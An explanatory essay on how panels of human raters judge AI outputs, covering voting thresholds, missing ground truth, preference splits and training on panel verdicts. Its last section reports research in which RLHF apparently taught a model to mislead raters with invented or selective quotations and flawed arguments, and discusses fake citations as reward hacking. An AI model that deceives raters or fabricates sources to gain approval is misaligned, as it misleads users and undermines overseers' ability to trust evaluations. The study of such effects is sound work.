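The threshold should depend on how serious each kind of error is, as it does in medicine. OpenAI accepts some false positives to detect more unsafe conversations, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. But requiring fewer flags is not always the right response when a missed harm is serious, because in Marshall and colleagues' model, raters who know this already flag freely. An organiser must therefore first measure how often raters flag harmful outputs and how often they flag harmless ones, for example on outputs whose status is known.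 None of the studies above tested this on AI outputs.

### A thousand outputs, ten of them harmful

Suppose a panel reviews 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are harmful, and each rater flags 80% of the harmful outputs and 10% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented, but the average rater in Russell's study did about as well.

In the "equally hard" column, every rater has an 80% chance of catching each of the 10 harmful outputs. In the "two subtle" column, only 20% of raters catch each of the 2 subtle outputs, and 95% catch each of the other 8. A single rater finds 8.0 on average in both cases, since 10 × 0.80 and 2 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.95 both equal 8.0. For any given output, raters' errors are independent.

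| Rule | Found, equally hard | Found, two subtle | False flags, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 8.0 | 8.0 | 99 |
| Any flag from three | 9.9 | 9.0 | 268 |
| Majority of three | 9.0 | 8.2 | 28 |
| Majority of five | 9.4 | 8.1 | 8 |
| Majority of nine | 9.8 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Three flags from nine | about 10 | 8.5 | 52 |

If all ten harmful outputs are equally hard to catch, three raters voting by majority find one more than a single rater and cut false flags from 99 to 28. If two of the ten are subtle, the same panel finds only about 0.2 more. Its chance of catching each subtle output is 10%, compared with 20% for a single rater, because most raters miss these outputs. This loss cancels over half of the gain on the other eight. Larger panels find fewer harmful outputs than the panel of three, and a panel of nine finds almost exactly the eight obvious ones.

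Single raters have the same average sensitivity in both columns, so an organiser can't tell from that average which column applies. The columns differ in which outputs raters miss. An organiser can check this by counting how many raters flag each output in a set known to be harmful. If few raters catch a group of those outputs, a majority vote will probably miss them.

Flagging an output when any one of three raters flags it catches about half of the harmful outputs that the majority misses in the second column, but it produces 268 false flags. A specialist who reviewed only the outputs on which the three raters disagreed would have to read about 270 outputs, and would find at most 0.8 more harmful ones than the majority did. Requiring flags from three of nine raters produces fewer false flags but needs three times as many ratings.

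The table also understates false flags, because its figures are calculated as if all harmless outputs were equally likely to raise suspicion. Some harmless outputs, perhaps a frank answer about drug doses or a violent scene in a story, will look harmful to most people, and voting will confirm those mistakes.

Harm is often much rarer than one output in 100. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a random million messages, a majority of three raters with the rates above would find about 90 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 28,000 others. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. This makes the panel's work practical, as a high share of cancers does in a mammography test set, but the resulting error rates don't describe ordinary use.

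### When there is no biopsy

The diagnostic studies all compared panel votes with an outside standard, such as pathology or follow-up. For many AI outputs, the only available standard is another group of raters. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes an AI auditor that flagged possible problems in 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, but their agreement on which flags were meaningful was only slight to fair. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgments were used as the standard.

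The same problem appears in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. Four AI judges accepted between 14 and 32 percentage points more answers than the stricter independent clinician, who accepted 52%. Compared with the clinician who accepted 70%, the same judges ranged from 4 points stricter to 14 points more lenient. Whether the AI judges are too lenient depends on which clinician is right, and the ratings alone don't show that.

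Taking the majority as the truth removes the ambiguity but makes the vote impossible to check. If most physicians wrongly accept an answer, the panel is scored as correct and the lone physician who objected as mistaken. A different panel can provide a partial check. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), expert panels scored AI diagnoses, and other doctors rescored 30 of the cases. A jury of AI models matched the original panels more closely than the second group of doctors did. The AI jury may be good, or it may only share the original panels' habits.

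Philipp's results suggest that AI judges, though a cheap way to enlarge a panel, add little to one another. The best AI judge agreed with the physicians' majority almost as often as a physician did (87.8% against 88.3%). The best combination of five AI judges had a kappa of 0.695, against 0.694 for that judge alone, even though the researchers picked the combination on the same questions they used to score it. Four of the five models that judged their own answers also rated them 8 to 16 points more favourably than models from other families did. The AI judges rarely abstained, while the typical physician's abstention rate rose from 2.7% on easy questions to 13.7% on the hardest, so including physicians gives a panel some warning that a question is beyond its members.

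*From Preference Data to Personalization* shows that a human majority is a weaker standard when the panel is split. An AI grader matched 93.3% of the verdicts on which all three people agreed and 78.6% of the two-to-one verdicts, though the second figure is rough because there were only 28 split verdicts. Organisers should still record how the panel split, since narrow majorities in the diagnostic data were also less likely to be right.

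Some tasks have answers that can be checked without a panel. Automatic tests can check a program, and researchers can plant known errors among the outputs. Organisers could use these items to measure raters' sensitivity and false-positive rates and then set the quorum, as Wolf and colleagues did with half of their mammograms. The measured rates would apply to real outputs only if the planted errors resembled the ones that AI systems make.

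### When raters differ because their tastes differ

Some ratings have no right answer. In *SocialArena*, all three raters chose the same label for 39.2% of items, two of the three agreed on 52.5%, and all three differed on 8.3%. Two raters picked at random agreed on about 57% of items, compared with 25% if they had guessed at random among the four labels. The raters' judgments have something in common, but it would be odd to call an outvoted rater wrong.

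When ratings depend on preference, voting identifies the more popular answer rather than removing errors. Suppose that 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. A single rater picks the more popular answer 60% of the time, a majority of three 65% and a majority of nine 73%. Larger panels converge on that answer, and the single label they produce doesn't show that 40% of people preferred the other. Sensitivity and specificity have no meaning without a correct answer, so a quorum can't be chosen to balance them.

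An organiser who wants to know what users like should keep the full distribution of votes, and should care more about who is on the panel than about its size. Pandita and colleagues cite work that treats disagreement over subjects like hate speech as information about different viewpoints. Many ratings mix questions of fact and preference. A physician who rejects an AI answer may think it is false or may dislike its wording, so it helps to ask about each separately, as the study of AI-written reviews did with correctness and importance.

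### Training on the panel's verdict

An AI system trained on a panel's ratings changes in response to them, whereas a tumour is not affected by how radiologists vote. If most raters approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training rewards the system for producing more answers of that kind. The shared errors that limit a diagnostic panel could then become more common over time.

Wen and colleagues tested this with single raters. An AI model answered questions about long stories and gave an argument for each answer. People had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right, and could consult the story. The researchers trained the model with RLHF, using either a reward model built for this task or one built from general preferences. Approval by human raters rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points, while the model's answers barely became more accurate. People also caught fewer of its wrong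 answers. The last two columns show calculated results for a majority vote of three raters, assuming that the raters are independent and that all wrong answers are equally convincing.

| Reward model | Wrong answers caught by one rater, before training | After training | By majority of three, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for the task | 59.0% | 34.9% | 63.4% | 28.0% |
| General preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% | 54.9% | 21.3% |

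A majority vote would have been slightly more accurate than one rater before the model was trained, but less accurate afterward, because most raters then misjudged the typical wrong answer. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selective quotations and subtly flawed arguments. On a programming task, training raised approval by 14.3 points, again with hardly any gain in correctness, and the programs more often passed the simple tests that people tend to write.

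Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disputed the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the story, so it could reward the right answer only by accident. The model in training received a story cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from it, and on those questions it could gain reward only by sounding right.

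They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer AI model, the full story and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they put the shortened stories back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward still did not rise at the expense of correctness. The original result seems to depend on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human ratings, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. In the programming experiment, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

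According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that Wen's paper never mentions this, and that the earlier judges had other sources of help. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. They question whether, and how strongly, ordinary training on hired raters' judgments produces the effect.

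The criticism makes Wen's numbers a weaker estimate of what happens in practice, but it also helps show when to expect the problem. In the corrected experiment, the reward model had what it needed to recognise a right answer, and training improved accuracy. The danger is greatest where raters lack the time, information or skill to tell right answers from wrong ones, and raters are also likely to share errors on those outputs.

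Neither team tested a panel, so its effect on training has to be inferred. Suppose a system's wrong answers go from fooling 10% of raters to fooling 20%. The chance of approval rises by 10 points with a single rater but by only 2 with a majority of nine, so a panel rewards that change less. If the answers go from fooling 45% of raters to fooling 55%, the chance of approval rises by 10 points with one rater and by 24 with nine. A large panel therefore protects against tricks that work on a few people but increases the reward for tricks that work on most.

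Made-up references are a likely example of an error that adding raters won't catch. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an answer with fake sources looks like a sourced one until somebody checks, and that checking is expensive and is left out when preference ratings are collected. Nine raters who don't look up the references will approve a well-made fake as readily as one. Paying one person to look them up would probably catch more fakes than paying eight more people to read the answer.
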